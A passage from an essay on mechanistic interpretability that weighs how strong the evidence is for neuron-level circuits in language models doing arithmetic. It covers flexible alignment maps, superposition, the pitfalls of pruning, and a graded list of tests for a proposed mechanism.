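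The circuit test was also lenient, since a circuit passed if it worked alone, even if the network worked equally well without it. Requiring the remaining neurons to fail would exclude circuits that have a complete backup elsewhere, but more than one circuit might still pass.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets us predict and control what a network does. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic view seriously, and mention that classical mechanics has two formulations that use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. This seems a good defence of describing the same neurons as either waves or heuristics, but it is a poor defence of saying that Llama adds angles *rather than* combining rough ranges and digits, because that claim is about which of two processes takes place.

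### Maps that can fit anything

The problem gets worse if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Sutter and colleagues proved that, in that case, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every answer can be reached from every layer.

Roughly, if each input produces distinct activations, an unrestricted map can decode the input from them. It can then rearrange the activations so that each swap produces a state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The match comes from the map, so it is not evidence about the network.

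Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. The task was to name the right person in a sentence with two names, and the algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names. Using a neural network of up to eight layers as the map, they reached essentially perfect interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task.

When the map was restricted to rotations, accuracy was nearly perfect only in a model that had learned the task, so the restricted test provides some evidence. But the restriction assumes that models store information along directions, and a rotation will miss any information stored another way. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

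The theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues themselves call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. These limits are only a partial defense, because they measured the accuracy in their experiments on examples they had not used to train the map. A better safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained network. If the search succeeds there too, its success comes from the map and not from anything the network learned.

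Arithmetic is in a relatively good position here. Sutter and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on number helices among evidence that models store some information non-linearly, and an angle is not a linear function of the activations. But each circle in a helix lies in a plane, and a rotation is enough to isolate that plane and swap its contents. Feucht and colleagues swapped activations along only a few directions when they moved sums between ordinary additions and questions about months, so their result doesn't depend on a flexible map.

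### Whether the neuron is the right unit

So far we have treated neurons, layers and directions interchangeably as the parts of a mechanism. The usual reason to doubt that single neurons are the right parts is that features outnumber neurons and have to share them. In superposition, features share neurons by having overlapping directions.

Three features can share two neurons, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

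| Feature | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | -0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | -0.5 | -0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three features, so it is polysemantic. When only one feature is present, a later layer can still detect A from a positive activation in neuron 1. If A and B occur together, neuron 1's activation is 0.5 and the signal for A is half as strong. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

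This may explain why a neuron such as 10436, which also seems to respond to years in ordinary text, seems to follow such a clear pattern on arithmetic prompts. A prompt like "226 - 68 =" contains little besides numbers and an operator, so most features that share a neuron with a number pattern should be absent. Beckmann and Queloz make a related distinction between sensitivity, where a feature activates when something is present, and specificity, where it activates strongly only when that thing is present. They also discuss a condition from the philosophical literature, that an activation represents something only if the model uses it in a way that explains the model's success.

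If superposition scattered every computation across neurons, neuron circuits should be much larger than circuits made of features from a sparse autoencoder. Arora and colleagues found that they need not be. They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where "The parents" should lead to "are" and "The parent" to "is". About 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and circuits of autoencoder features were no sparser. (They count a neuron separately at each token position.)

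Arora and colleagues attribute earlier, less favourable comparisons to two choices. First, researchers had often used the entries of an MLP's output vector instead of its hidden neurons, as Stolfo and colleagues did for arithmetic, which makes circuits about 100 times larger. This is probably because the activation function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages the model to align its features with those neurons, while nothing encourages it to align them with the output entries. Second, researchers had used a noisier method to estimate each neuron's importance. Arora and colleagues' own method simplifies the network's non-linear steps to compute these estimates, but they ran all the final tests on the original network.

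A second experiment is closer to showing how parts work together. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, so it had to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Out of 257 influential neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, as we would expect if those neurons hold the intermediate step. Steering changed the top answer for five of the six groups. However, the researchers chose the neurons by hand and picked the steering strength separately for each group, from a range of up to four times the normal activation.

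A circuit of 200 neurons is small, but counting the connections between neurons makes a circuit much larger. When Arora and colleagues selected connections for subject-verb agreement, starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. An arithmetic circuit with 3,200 neurons per operator is unlikely to be simpler.

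### Small circuits by design

One way to get circuits with fewer connections is to train a network that has few to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing nearly all their weights to be zero, up to 999 out of 1,000. They then pruned each model, searching for the smallest set of parts that could still do a given task. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

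For one task, closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, the circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and every connection has an explanation. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average, causing the model to close long nested lists incorrectly. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about prompts not used to find the circuit is much better evidence than high faithfulness on the original task.

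A 2026 replication shows why such predictions matter. It used small models trained on simple stories, and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the pruning method also found circuits for things the model doesn't do. In one nonsense task, the next word was supposed to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 parts got this right more than 95% of the time, while the circuit for choosing the correct pronoun had about 10 parts.

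In another test, the circuit had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people, and the prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman. A circuit can get all of these prompts right by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Pruning often produced circuits that used this shortcut, which fails whenever both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have been doing something else. Some parts also had a different role after pruning, including one that tracked the first person's gender in the pruned network but not in the full one.

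These results are evidence against the pruning method more than against sparse training. The replication also set removed parts to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Pruning can mislead because choosing what to delete is itself a kind of training. With 1,000 parts there are $2^{1000}$ possible circuits, and selecting among them only for small size and good performance can produce a solution that the model never used.

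This should be less of a problem for the arithmetic circuits. Nikankin and colleagues rank neurons by the effect of patching each one in the full model and keep the highest-ranked ones, so they don't search for a combination that happens to work. Their circuits could still miss neurons or include unnecessary ones, but they are unlikely to contain a method the model doesn't use.

### Removing a neuron and replacing it

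Most experiments on heuristic neurons either remove the neurons or keep them. These experiments test where the computation happens, and they don't require a neuron's label to be accurate, because a kept neuron retains its real activation, including all the detail the label leaves out.

Suppose two neurons both have the label "results from 150 to 180". Within that range, neuron A's activation rises steadily from 0 to 1 and neuron B's falls from 1 to 0. At 158, A is at 0.27 and B at 0.73. If A promotes higher numbers and B lower ones, the pair gives a fairly precise estimate of the result. That estimate depends on how the activations change within the range, which the label leaves out. Removing both neurons would still seem to confirm the label, because it would mostly damage problems with results from 150 to 180.

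Replacing each activation with what the label implies would expose this. For labelled neuron $i$ and problem $a - b$, the replacement could be

$$\hat{c}_i(a,b) = \begin{cases} \mu_i^{\text{fit}} & \text{if the problem fits the label} \\ \mu_i^{\text{other}} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where the two values are the neuron's average activations on problems that fit and problems that don't, computed on a separate set of problems. Neurons A and B would now both be at about 0.5 for every result from 150 to 180, and the model could no longer use them to tell 158 from 178. Kantamneni and Tegmark's replacement of neuron inputs with fitted waves is a test of this type, and a version with two-level labels would allow a direct comparison between the two accounts.

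The test should replace all the neurons at once, because replacing one at a time is too easy to pass when the others can compensate. A control that shuffles the labels among neurons should fail the test. The test also needs a rule for neurons without a label, and setting them to their average activation would be the strictest choice.

Labels that refer to the result need special care. To decide whether 226 - 68 fits "results from 150 to 180", the experimenter has to do the subtraction, and then gives the model part of the answer. With enough such labels the model might answer perfectly, but this would show only that these neurons can express the answer. To test how the model finds it, the rule for each neuron should use only what earlier parts provide, starting with the two numbers. This standard is demanding, but without it the explanation leaves out how the model gets from the numbers to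 the neuron's activation.

### Sums that the model gets right

Testing circuits only on problems that the model solves fits poorly with Machamer and colleagues' definition, in which a mechanism produces regular changes, meaning that it works in the same way always or for the most part. Pythia-6.9B gets most subtractions wrong, so a circuit for the few it gets right may describe an unusual set of easy cases.

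The selection also hides whether a neuron responds to the true result or to the model's answer, because the two are the same number whenever the model is right. Llama 3 8B rarely gets a subtraction wrong, so they match in nearly every square of its activation grids.

Errors can help show whether a neuron follows the true difference or the answer that the model is about to give. Suppose the model answers 246 - 68 with 188 instead of 178. If neuron 12439 has its usual high activation for the range from 150 to 180, it follows the true difference, and something else caused the mistake. If it is inactive, either it follows the model's upcoming answer or the mistake happened before layer 24. Patching earlier layers could distinguish these cases. We might learn more about the neuron's place in the mechanism from a few hundred such errors than from thousands of correct answers.

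### Tests for a proposed mechanism

The tests below are ordered from least to most demanding. The first three are about where the computation happens, the fourth is about what the parts respond to, and the rest are about how those parts produce the answer.

1. Patching the chosen parts with values from other sums changes the answer far more often than patching equally many random parts of the same layers.
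2. The chosen parts are enough for the right answer, and the rest of the network fails without them. The result holds for more than one kind of ablation, and the researchers count correct answers as well as logits.
3. A second search with different prompts finds largely the same parts. If another set works equally well, the researchers report it.
4. Each label fits problems that played no part in choosing it, including those that activate the neuron only weakly. The same labelling method finds far fewer matches among unimportant neurons or in an untrained network.
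5. Swapping one intermediate value produces the specific wrong answer that the proposed algorithm predicts, such as 152 for 226 - 68. The alignment map is simple, and the same search fails on an untrained network.
6. The model still answers correctly when a rule based on the description replaces the activations of all the chosen neurons at once, and fails when the descriptions are shuffled.
7. Each rule uses only information from earlier parts, so that an unbroken chain leads from the tokens "226", "-" and "68" to the logit of "158".
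8. The account predicts, in advance, which new problems the model will get wrong and which wrong numbers it will give.
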